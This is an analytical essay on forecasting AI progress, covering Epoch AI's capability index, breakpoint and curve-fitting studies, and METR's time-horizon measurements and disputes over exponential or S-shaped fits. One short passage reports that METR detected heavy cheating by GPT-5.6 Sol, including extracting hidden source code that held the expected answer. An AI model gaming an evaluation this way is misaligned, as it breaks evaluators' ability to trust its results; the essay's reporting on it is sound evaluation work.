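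The top score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a benchmark of advanced mathematics, rose from about 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months. The first score dates from July 2025, when Epoch AI launched the tier with 50 problems. That December, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) still put the hardest benchmarks well beyond the ability of any model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved the second score in September 2026, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). The two scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch AI released a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems in June 2026, but the rise is far too large for that change to explain. Only about one problem's worth of score is left to gain, so Tier 4 can no longer show how fast AI is improving at mathematics.

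Forecasters still fit exponentials to percentage scores, which cannot exceed 100%. In early 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, published four such fits as evidence that AI was improving exponentially. A reply on Substack, *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, examines the curves. The curve for GDPval, which compares models with human experts, is fitted to five scores and doubles every 237 days. It reached 87% on 5 March and would have passed 100% around 21 April. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores range from about 12% to 94%, and the fitted curve is above the scores of all eight of the latest models.

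The reply is right about the curves, but it is wrong to treat their S-shape as evidence that AI itself is improving more slowly, because a score can flatten whether growth in ability is steady, slowing or accelerating. Suppose a model's ability grows at a constant rate and its score is a logistic function of ability. The yearly scores might then be 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The yearly gain falls from 23 percentage points to 7 although ability never slows down. If ability began to grow twice as fast once the score reached 50%, the next two scores would be 88% and 98%, and the gain would still fall, from 38 points to 10.

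Scores also depend on the prompt, computing budget and harness (the software through which the model works on the task) that testers choose. According to the reply, the leading entry on Pencil Puzzle Bench, a set of logic puzzles, cost $8.08 per attempt, while GPT-5.1 on a medium setting cost $0.28. Some of the rise in scores may therefore come from spending more on each answer, but spending can't explain all of it, because o1, one of the lowest scorers, cost three times as much per attempt as GPT-5.1.

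S-shaped curves have a mixed record as forecasts of benchmark scores. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) found that scores were moderately predictable from training compute, but especially hard to forecast before models reached the steep part of the curve. A known ceiling removes one unknown from the logistic, but it is still hard to tell from early data when the steep part will come. Schaeffer and colleagues later found that predictability also depends on the metric used to score the tasks. Ho and colleagues instead combined many benchmarks into one index and extended its trend in a straight line. A September 2024 forecast made this way would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

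### From scores to a capability index

Epoch AI's combined measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses an item response model, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. The central equation is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b·(C_m − D_b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here C_m is the capability of model m and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The slope α_b, also called discrimination, determines how quickly the expected score rises as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The link function σ converts the gap between capability and difficulty into a score. It is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and its horizontal axis is capability instead of time.

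To get from a score s back to an ability, one solves the equation for the gap:

C − D = ln(s/(1 − s))/α.

For scores of 27%, 50% and 88%, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer is very nearly −1, 0 and 2. If three models get these scores on the same test, the gap in ability between the second and third is twice the gap between the first and second. In percentage points, the gaps are 38 and 23, a ratio of about 1.7.

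The size of each gap depends on the slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a slope of 0.08 for WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual tasks, and 0.21 for the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. The two gaps are therefore about 12 and 25 ECI points on WeirdML, and about 5 and 9 on ARC-AGI. A model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

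The model can also compare systems that have no useful test in common. Suppose that system A scores 27% and system B 88% on an easy test, while B scores 27% and system C 88% on a hard one, and that both tests have a slope of 1. B is then 3 units above A, and C is 3 units above B. The equation implies that A would score about 2% on the hard test and C about 99% on the easy one, so neither test could measure the 6 units between A and C. Their comparison depends entirely on B, and would be more reliable with more systems in B's position.

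Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They then estimated capabilities, difficulties and slopes by minimizing squared error, with a penalty on extreme values.

The equation does not fix the zero point or the unit of the scale. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an older language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the ECI, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models scored 1.81 and 2.65 on the original scale, so one original unit is roughly 24 ECI points. The frontier advanced by 0.55 units a year in the original analysis, or about 13 ECI points a year.

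Epoch AI now calculates the index with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible scores for every model except the two anchors, whose scores Epoch AI fixes by definition. The calculation does not use dates or training compute, so the index does not assume any trend over time.

A single capability index can hide differences between models. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. Gemini models showed roughly the reverse pattern. The index still predicted most scores fairly well, with an average R-squared of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 results.

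### The first signs of a bend

Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The best fit put the breakpoint in April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 units a year afterwards. The increase in pace was a factor of 1.95, just short of the factor of 2 they were looking for.

Ho and colleagues also ran the method on simulated data in which progress never sped up. It gave false positives in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under some conditions. So even if the method detected every real speed-up, a positive result would be only 2.6 times as likely when progress had accelerated as when it hadn't. They therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

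Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* repeated the analysis with data from December 2021 to December 2025. The 17 record-setting models gave a breakpoint of 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 ECI points a year before it and 15.5 after it. The bent line had a lower AIC than a single straight line, by 5.2 points, and a lower BIC, by 3.4. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the bent line had the lower AIC in 90% of samples and the lower BIC in about 80%. The 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, so the evidence was stronger for some acceleration than for a near-doubling.

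Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. But the 90% interval for the breakpoint, March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ends before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. This mismatch may come from the choice of curve. The two lines had to meet at the breakpoint, so they could not represent a sudden jump, and a jump in September would have pulled the breakpoint to an earlier date. Epoch AI also compared the bent line only with a straight one, and a curve that sped up gradually might have fit just as well.

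### Epoch AI's 2026 study

The April 2026 study dealt with both problems. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of capability. The measures were:

- the ECI, with an earlier result for GPT-3.5 added to extend it back to March 2022;
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time;
- a mathematics index made from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, practice papers for an American mathematics competition and results from the MathArena site;
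- an index made from the second version of WeirdML.

For the last two, Epoch AI fitted item response models to results on individual questions, whereas the ECI uses only the average score on each benchmark. For WeirdML, Epoch AI also corrected for lucky guesses and for tasks on which a perfect score is impossible.

In the table, y is the measure and t is time in years.

| Curve | Formula | Progress it implies |
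|---|---|---|
| Single straight line | y = a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | A possible jump and a new constant pace |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break, whichever has the better BIC | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | A pace that rises ever more gently |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | A pace that rises by the same amount each year |
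| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | A rising pace, depending on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | A pace that rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at a finite date |

These shapes describe y, so their meaning depends on the measure. The time horizon is on a log scale, so a straight line means that task length grows exponentially, and an exponential curve means that the logarithm of task length grows exponentially.

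Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. The first used only models that set a record on release, and the second used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third assigned each day the highest score reached so far. The fourth drew a straight line from each record to the next, which guards against mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress.

Epoch AI compared the curves with an expanding-window test that gave each one at least four or five data points at the start. The first windows closed in January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI calculated errors at several forecast horizons but chose six months as the main one beforehand, so it could not pick the horizon with the most striking result. To check whether the ranking depended on a few observations, it ran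 trials that left out one data point or, for the daily series, a tenth of the data. A curve counted as a close rival if it beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials.

On three of the four measures, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up rather than followed a single straight line. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models performed best across the three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. These conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data. However, several other accelerating curves also performed well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

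WeirdML showed no speed-up, and the single straight line gave the best forecasts. Epoch AI suggests the benchmark may not reward the skills developers have recently trained. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, a setting that has not been a focus of recent reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

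The winning curve had an advantage over its rivals because Epoch AI split the models into two groups after it knew that reasoning models had become important. A forecaster at the start of 2024 would not have known to make that split, and the early windows for the ECI and the time horizon contained no reasoning models from which to estimate a separate trend. The result is therefore good evidence that the split describes what happened, but weaker evidence that anyone could have used it to forecast the change.

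For take-off, it matters whether the pace of progress changed once or keeps rising. The reasoning split contains a single change, which a new training method could produce without AI speeding up AI research. The exponential and hyperbolic curves imply continued acceleration. Six-month forecasts cannot distinguish these possibilities well because the curves have little time to diverge.

A longer series now favours the single change. With data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the frontier for reasoning models has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The reasoning trend rests on 13 record-setting models, from o1-mini at 136.6 to Claude Fable 5 at 162.5. If progress had kept accelerating strongly, the later models should have risen above the line. When the index launched, a gain of 5 ECI points corresponded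 to about one doubling of METR's time horizon, so a linear rise in ECI can correspond to exponential growth in task length.

The scores of non-reasoning models don't fit easily with Epoch AI's explanation. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next model to set a record, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 in February 2024. A year later GPT-4.5 reached 137.6. The best score among non-reasoning models therefore rose by 0.3 points in the first year and 11 in the second, and the average of 6 points a year does not show this change.

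The first year may look unusually slow because GPT-4 was so far ahead when it came out. In Epoch AI's earlier data, it scored about 7 points more than GPT-3.5 had a year before. But averaging the slow year with the fast one before it still gives growth of only about 4 points a year until February 2024, compared with 11 in the following year. Reasoning alone can't explain a speed-up in models that don't use it. Epoch AI says the division between reasoning and non-reasoning models is imperfect, because developers also increased reinforcement learning and the computing used to produce answers at around the same time. Some late non-reasoning models may have benefited from part of this. Alternatively, the scale itself may have changed in a way that made all newer models appear to improve faster.

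### Whether the scale produced the bend

How large any speed-up appears depends on how the scale is spaced. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It also treats a change in the slope as a sign of faster or slower progress. Epoch AI warns that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points, but reading the slope this way still requires equal intervals to represent equal amounts of capability.

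Those intervals depend partly on the link function. In the earlier example, the logistic link made the step from 50% to 88% twice as large as the step from 27% to 50%. Other reasonable links give different ratios for the same three scores.

| Assumed link | Size of the second step relative to the first |
|---|---|
| S-curve that leaves 0% slowly and reaches 100% abruptly | 1.4 |
| Straight line cut off at 0% and 100% | 1.7 |
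| Logistic | 2.0 |
| S-curve that leaves 0% abruptly and approaches 100% slowly | 2.7 |

The first and last rows use the complementary log-log and log-log functions, two standard alternatives to the logistic. Ho and colleagues tried the straight line cut off at both ends and found that it did about as well as the logistic in cross-validation. Its squared error was slightly smaller, 0.0095 against 0.0098, but the logistic did better on AIC and BIC. The scores therefore give no strong reason to prefer one spacing to the other.

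If every benchmark could have its own link function, the data would fix only the order of the models. One could stretch the top half of the capability scale to twice its length, stretch each benchmark's curve to match, and predict the same scores. The ECI avoids this by assuming that benchmark curves differ only in position and steepness. This assumption is convenient, but nobody has a theory of AI capability that implies it.

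The choice of link probably matters less for the long-term trend than the table suggests. Several benchmarks contribute to the estimate at most points on the ECI scale, some near their floor and others near their ceiling, so errors in the shape of the link should partly cancel. These errors could produce a lasting bend in 2024 only if they differed between older and newer benchmarks.

Differences in slope between benchmarks could exaggerate recent gains. Critics of the index argue that benchmarks released since 2024 tend to discriminate more sharply between models, so a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score. The item response model corrects for this if it estimates the slopes accurately. But new benchmarks often have few results, many of them close to 0%, which reveal little about the slope. The method also assumes that slopes do not differ too much. The current ECI pulls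 them towards a shared centre, and Epoch AI's mathematics index penalises extreme ones. If the model underestimates the slope of a sharp new benchmark, it will overestimate the capability gains behind higher scores on it.

For example, suppose a benchmark's true slope is 0.21 but the model estimates 0.15. A rise in score from 20% to 80% then looks like a gain of 18 ECI points when the true gain is 13. Steady progress would appear to speed up by a factor of 1.4 once such benchmarks dominated the index. To create the whole 1.85-fold bend in Epoch AI's earlier analysis, the estimated slopes of the newer benchmarks would have to be about 46% too low relative to those of the older ones. That is a large error, but a smaller one could still exaggerate a real speed-up.

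A benchmark's release date alone doesn't determine its slope. ARC-AGI, released in 2019, is much steeper than WeirdML, released in 2025. Any argument from newer benchmarks therefore has to be about averages, and it depends on which benchmarks have most of the weight at each capability level.

The choice of benchmark subjects could also bend the curve. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. If test designers added more of these tasks just as developers began to train models on them, a general index would increasingly measure what the new models did best. The gains would be real, but they would not show that AI was improving faster at everything. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well, and Epoch AI warns that progress on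 other tasks may not have sped up in the same way.

People's impressions of new models offer a rough check on the index's intervals. In a version of the index that includes older models, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1.0, yet many people found the second step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made it feel smaller, and note that data on the oldest models are sparse. Both explanations are plausible, but the example shows that treating equal intervals as equally impressive has little independent support.

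Epoch AI argues that the acceleration is real because different measures agree, separating reasoning models from other models also worked on later data, and there is a likely cause. Models began to use reasoning and more reinforcement learning at about the time progress sped up, and the largest gains came where those methods should help most. The result also doesn't depend on how Epoch AI counts releases.

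The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. The ECI includes MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and the competition papers that form much of the mathematics index, so the two share some scores. METR uses different tasks, but its time horizon also comes from a logistic model fitted to tasks that vary widely in difficulty. An error that affects this kind of model could appear in all three measures.

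Ho and colleagues' robustness checks do not settle the matter either. When they dropped benchmarks at random, the median growth rate stayed almost the same, at 0.54 units a year. But random removal leaves roughly the same mixture of old and new benchmarks, so it cannot reveal a systematic difference between them. In another check, models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks for which leading developers had reported results than on other benchmarks, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is evidence against widespread tuning to particular benchmarks, but it does not address whether newer benchmarks are steeper.

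A better test would follow old and new models on the same benchmark. In the item response model, ln(s/(1 − s)) equals α(C − D). The slope α and difficulty D are constant on a single benchmark, so if capability C starts to grow twice as fast, ln(s/(1 − s)) must too, whatever the values of α and D. Researchers could look for the 2024 bend on each benchmark where models from both periods score well away from 0% and 100%. A real acceleration should appear on many benchmarks at about the same time. If the bend came from errors in the slopes, progress on each benchmark would look steady, and the change would appear only when the index moved from older tests to newer ones.

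The test would need the same harness and computing budget for every model, and it should include tasks outside programming and mathematics. It would still depend on the logistic link, so researchers should repeat it with the alternatives. WeirdML is the closest to such a test so far, because it gives all models the same tasks under the same restrictions. Critics of the scale would expect its straight line, but the line also fits Epoch AI's explanation that developers have not trained for this setting. A year of earlier data is too short to choose between the two explanations.

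Simulation could also test the objection. In Ho and colleagues' simulation, benchmark difficulty and model capability both rose steadily. A new version could keep progress steady but make later benchmarks discriminate more sharply between models, using the actual release dates and gaps in the data, and then calculate the index as Epoch AI does now. If the simulated index often bent as much as the real one, the claim of a 2024 speed-up would need evidence from outside the index. If such bends were rare, differences in discrimination would be unlikely to explain the speed-up.

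## METR's time horizons and the dispute over exponential, superexponential and S-shaped fits

METR's time horizon is measured in hours of skilled human work and isn't capped at 100%, so a doubling is easier to interpret than a gain in index points. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that trend continued, AI systems would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. Critics have since fitted other curves to the same data, some flattening within a year or two and others rising much faster than METR's.

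### From test results to a doubling time

METR starts with a suite of automatically scored tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them, and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. Where it has no such times, a researcher estimates the length. Each AI model then attempts each task several times, typically eight.

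The first step is a logistic regression for each model:

P(success) = σ(β·(ln h − ln t)).

Here t is the task's length and h is the 50% time horizon, since a task with t = h gives σ(0), or one half. The slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The formula resembles the item response model behind the ECI, with human working time in place of an inferred difficulty. Solving it for the length at which a model succeeds with probability p gives

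horizon at p = h·(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's fit gives a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.59. The curve is shallow, so a task has to be ten times shorter for the success rate to rise from 50% to 80%.

In the second step, METR plots the logarithm of h against release date for the record-setting models and draws a straight line through the points. The slope gives the doubling time. METR (2026) published the following estimates in January, when it enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228.

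| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, current suite | Growth per year, current suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6× |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

The current suite has no results for models from before 2023, so the figure for the period since 2019 combines both suites. The choice of tasks partly determines whether progress since 2023 looks like a continuation or a speed-up. On the new suite, the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes made the trend line steeper, although the models were the same.

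One of the study's main authors warned in a post for METR (2026) that people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence does not fully support. A two-hour horizon measures how difficult a task a model can manage, not how long it can work alone. The model usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The people METR timed came to each task without background knowledge. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is best thought of as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

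### The March 2026 correction and the edge of the task suite

Until 3 March 2026, METR's regression included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. Most of the results for a strong model come from tasks shorter than its horizon, and a flatter curve through those results reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR (2026) found that removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. The January doubling times predate this correction, but would change little. If the reduction grew steadily to 20% over two years, the shortest doubling time would lengthen from 89 days to about 92.

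Other choices in the first step matter more. The logistic curve gives very short tasks a success probability close to 1, so a few failures on them can flatten the whole curve. METR demonstrated this by changing the results for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the changed results were strictly better than the real ones, the fitted curve became steeper, which lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and almost doubled its 80% horizon.

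METR then tried about ten alternative curves. Their estimates for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. METR also tested how well each curve predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The best was a logistic with one slope for all models. It puts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at a little over eight hours, while the headline figure of 12 hours comes from a curve that predicts slightly worse.

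The choice of tasks is a larger source of uncertainty. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR estimates that 80% of the estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true value. The longest estimates are more likely to be too long than too short, as extreme values in noisy data usually are, and this inflates the horizons of the best models. An approximate correction for noise lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems.

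The forum post *How to game the METR plot* objects that the original suite had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range it used to measure progress in 2025. Adding tasks has not solved the problem, because models keep reaching the upper end of the suite's task lengths. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

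A model's estimated time horizon can also depend heavily on how evaluators detect and score cheating, as it did when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

Some critics, including Witkin in *Against the METR graph*, reject the measure altogether. Witkin argues that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. Both objections affect the estimated length of the horizons more than their growth rate. If the people METR timed took twice as long as a typical expert on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. A bias that grew with task length would change the doubling time, and there are too few measured times for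 long tasks to rule this out.

### A sigmoid with its inflection in June 2025

METR gives two reasons on its tracker for not fitting a logistic curve to the trend. One is that early data cannot determine the curve's ceiling, which is correct. The other is that growth in the horizon has shown no sign of slowing, but a logistic curve still far below its ceiling would show no sign of slowing either.

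Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used least squares to fit a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Kwa and colleagues had reported that a sigmoid put the inflection point far in the future, but this fit put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

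The main reason to doubt this date is that the errors were calculated on raw horizons, so the last few models dominate the fit. METR's original suite gave GPT-4 a horizon of 5.4 minutes. A curve that put GPT-4's horizon at zero would add only about 2 to the mean squared error, which was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. The fit therefore mostly describes a handful of models from late 2024 and 2025, whose horizons rose by a roughly constant number of minutes per month, and it provides little evidence about a ceiling.

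Later models soon passed the ceiling of the curve fitted by Ge and colleagues. METR's estimates for the models released just before and after the inflection date were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 for Grok 4. The ceiling is twice the level at inflection, so it must be roughly three and a half hours. In December 2025, METR had already published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same suite, although the interval was 110 to 1,268 minutes, so the true value could have been below the ceiling. METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 comes from the new suite, which tends to give recent models longer horizons, but even a ceiling 50% higher would be well below 12 hours. Mythos Preview then reached about four hours at 80% success, a stricter standard than Ge and colleagues used for their curve.

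The failure of this sigmoid does not show that METR's exponential is correct, or establish any particular pace. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes on the current suite in August 2025. Doubling times of 197, 131 and 89 days would give horizons of about 7, 9 and 15 hours respectively six months later. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 contains all three values.

#### Base and reasoning ability

The paper also has a more interesting model, which splits a model's horizon into two parts:

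h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d)).

Here d is the release date, b is the ability of the base model and r is the contribution of reasoning training, which is zero for models that didn't have it. Both b and r are logistic curves. Ge and colleagues suggest that progress in base models slowed as scaling became too expensive, and that reasoning then kept the total rising. In their fit, base ability has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning has its on 6 June 2026.

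They compared this version with others by the squared error on raw horizons.

| Curve | What the fit optimised | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | Raw horizons | 27 |
| Two-part model with sigmoids | Results on individual tasks | 204 |
| METR's exponential | Logged horizons | 340 |
| Two-part model with splines | Results on individual tasks | 512 |
| Two-part model with exponentials | Results on individual tasks | 2,875 |

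The ranking is weak evidence for the sigmoids, because only the single sigmoid was chosen to minimise the error in the last column. The two-part model with exponentials becomes METR's curve when γ₂ is close to zero, so it could do at least as well as that curve, yet its error is eight times larger. It was evidently fitted to a different objective. Ge and colleagues themselves call the comparison unfair for this reason.

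Their theorem is meant to explain how an exponential could arise from technologies that each level off. It concerns a product of k logistic curves whose inflection points are a distance α apart, with α at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α)·σ(x − 2α)· … ·σ(x − kα).

Before x = 0, the product stays within a factor of five of a pure exponential with growth rate k. After the last inflection point, it lies between 1/4 and 1 and can hardly grow. In between, it is roughly

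f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)·(k − x/α)²),

and its growth rate is k − x/α. With five technologies, the rate falls from 5 to 4 after the first inflection point, then to 3, and so on to zero. A product of many sigmoids can look exponential for a while because losing one of them changes the rate only slightly.

But this product's growth rate can never rise, because the logarithm of a logistic curve always bends downwards, and so does a sum of such logarithms. METR's doubling times got shorter, from 197 days over the whole period to 89 since 2024. The two-part regression can reproduce a speed-up only because of the "1 +" in its formula, which the theorem leaves out. With that term, a new technology barely changes the total at first, then multiplies it by some factor and levels off. A succession of technologies that each multiplied the horizon tenfold in two years would keep it close to an exponential for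 as long as new ones arrived on time.

On this view, exponential growth will continue only if developers find another advance comparable to reasoning. Ge and colleagues leave open whether they will. The early plateau in base models is the weakest part of this account, because the best non-reasoning models gained far more on the ECI in the year to February 2025 than in the year before.

Ge and colleagues scored every curve on the data used to fit it, their model has more parameters than METR's, and they have not validated the assumption that abilities multiply. Their conclusions are cautious: they call continued exponential growth plausible and say that data alone cannot rule out either view. The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract describes the same sigmoid fit, two-part model and conclusion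 about the inflection point, and adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

New results have contradicted the single sigmoid but not yet the two-part model. The two-part model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came too early to test one against the other. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is some evidence against an early plateau, but a logistic still grows quickly for some time after its inflection point.

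### Four shapes and a horizon of 125 years

METR's two-step method treats each horizon as a known number after the first step. The forum post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* instead estimates everything together in a Bayesian model. A task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it, plus a random component because tasks of the same length often differ in difficulty. Each AI model has an ability, and ability follows one of four curves over time. A straight line in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon.

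All four curves fit the data almost equally well, but as the table shows, they give very different dates for when the 50% horizon would reach one month and 125 years of human work. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has used a horizon of about 125 years as a threshold for fully automated coding.

| Ability over time | One month | 125 years | 95% interval for 125 years |
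|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never | – |

A time horizon must double 10.6 times to grow from one month to 125 years (1,500 months). At the straight line's estimated doubling time of 4.3 months, this takes 45 months, or just under four years. The quadratic takes about two years because its doubling time keeps getting shorter.

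The analysis also tried a hyperbolic curve, but its estimated date for infinite ability hardly moved from the author's initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about that date. The data also can't distinguish the saturating curve from the others, since it fits equally well, yet it almost never reaches a time horizon of even one month. For a policymaker, the difference between reaching one month in 2028 and never reaching it matters more than the difference between reaching it in 2029 and in 2032.

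The scores come from leave-one-out cross-validation, not from a test on later data. In Epoch AI's expanding-window test of the same measure, a single straight line did worse than curves that speed up. METR's side replied that results going back to 2019 would favour a straight line or a power law that rises slightly faster. When the author added the earlier models, the fits still came out nearly equal, but the combined series has a visible kink around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that none of the four smooth curves fits well.

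The same post claims that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. METR's side replied that its regression already pools all tasks of a given length, so the slope largely accounts for the effect. A statistician who works with METR built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspects this is because he handled estimated task lengths separately from measured ones. The dispute greatly changes the estimated horizon length but, according to the post, shifts the dates by only about a year.

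### Lindy's law

If the data don't show which curve is right, a forecaster might use a general rule about how long trends last, as Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential ends but notes that forecasters often predict the end too early. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters repeatedly predicted that solar installations would. He considers Ge and colleagues' sigmoid a better example of this mistake than either.

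Alexander says the best approach is to understand the process behind a trend. For someone who doesn't, he recommends Lindy's law, by which a process will last about as long again as it already has. The justification is that someone observing a process at a random moment is unlikely to be seeing it just before it ends. If a trend is a years old, the chance that it survives another s years is a/(a + s). Alexander dates the current era of AI to 2019, which makes it seven years old, so the chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or about 22%.

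The 22% chance that the trend ends within two years comes from a formula that gives a median of seven more years. Alexander also writes that the trend should continue for seven more years "on average", but the average under this formula is infinite, because a few trends last extremely long. For the average to be seven years within the same family of distributions, the chance of the trend surviving two more years must be (7/9)², which raises the chance that it ends in that time to 40%.

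The starting date matters even more. Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed shape. METR's doubling time shortened in about 2024. If that was a change of shape, the trend is only about two years old and, by his rule, has a 50% chance of changing again within two years. The rule also counts a further speed-up as a change of shape, so 22% is not the probability of a plateau.

Lindy's law also assumes that we are observing the trend at a random moment, which is doubtful. People began to argue about METR's graph because it was rising steeply, and steep stretches may be more common near the middle of an S-curve. Alexander's list of premature sigmoids also leaves out exponential fits that failed almost at once, such as OpenAI's 2018 fit to training compute. Lindy's law is a reasonable answer to someone who is certain that the trend will end this year, but it adds little to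 a forecast for anyone who knows what has been driving the horizon.

The post *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. Spending on a new method can grow much faster than total spending only while its share is small. Unlike Lindy's law or a fitted sigmoid, this argument gives a reason why the trend would slow and a quantity to track, which is reinforcement learning's share of compute spending.

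### Reliability per step as a mechanism

A simple model shows how the horizon could grow exponentially. Suppose a task consists of n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task. Its chance of success is pⁿ, and the 50% horizon is the n for which this equals one half:

n₅₀ = ln 0.5 / ln p.

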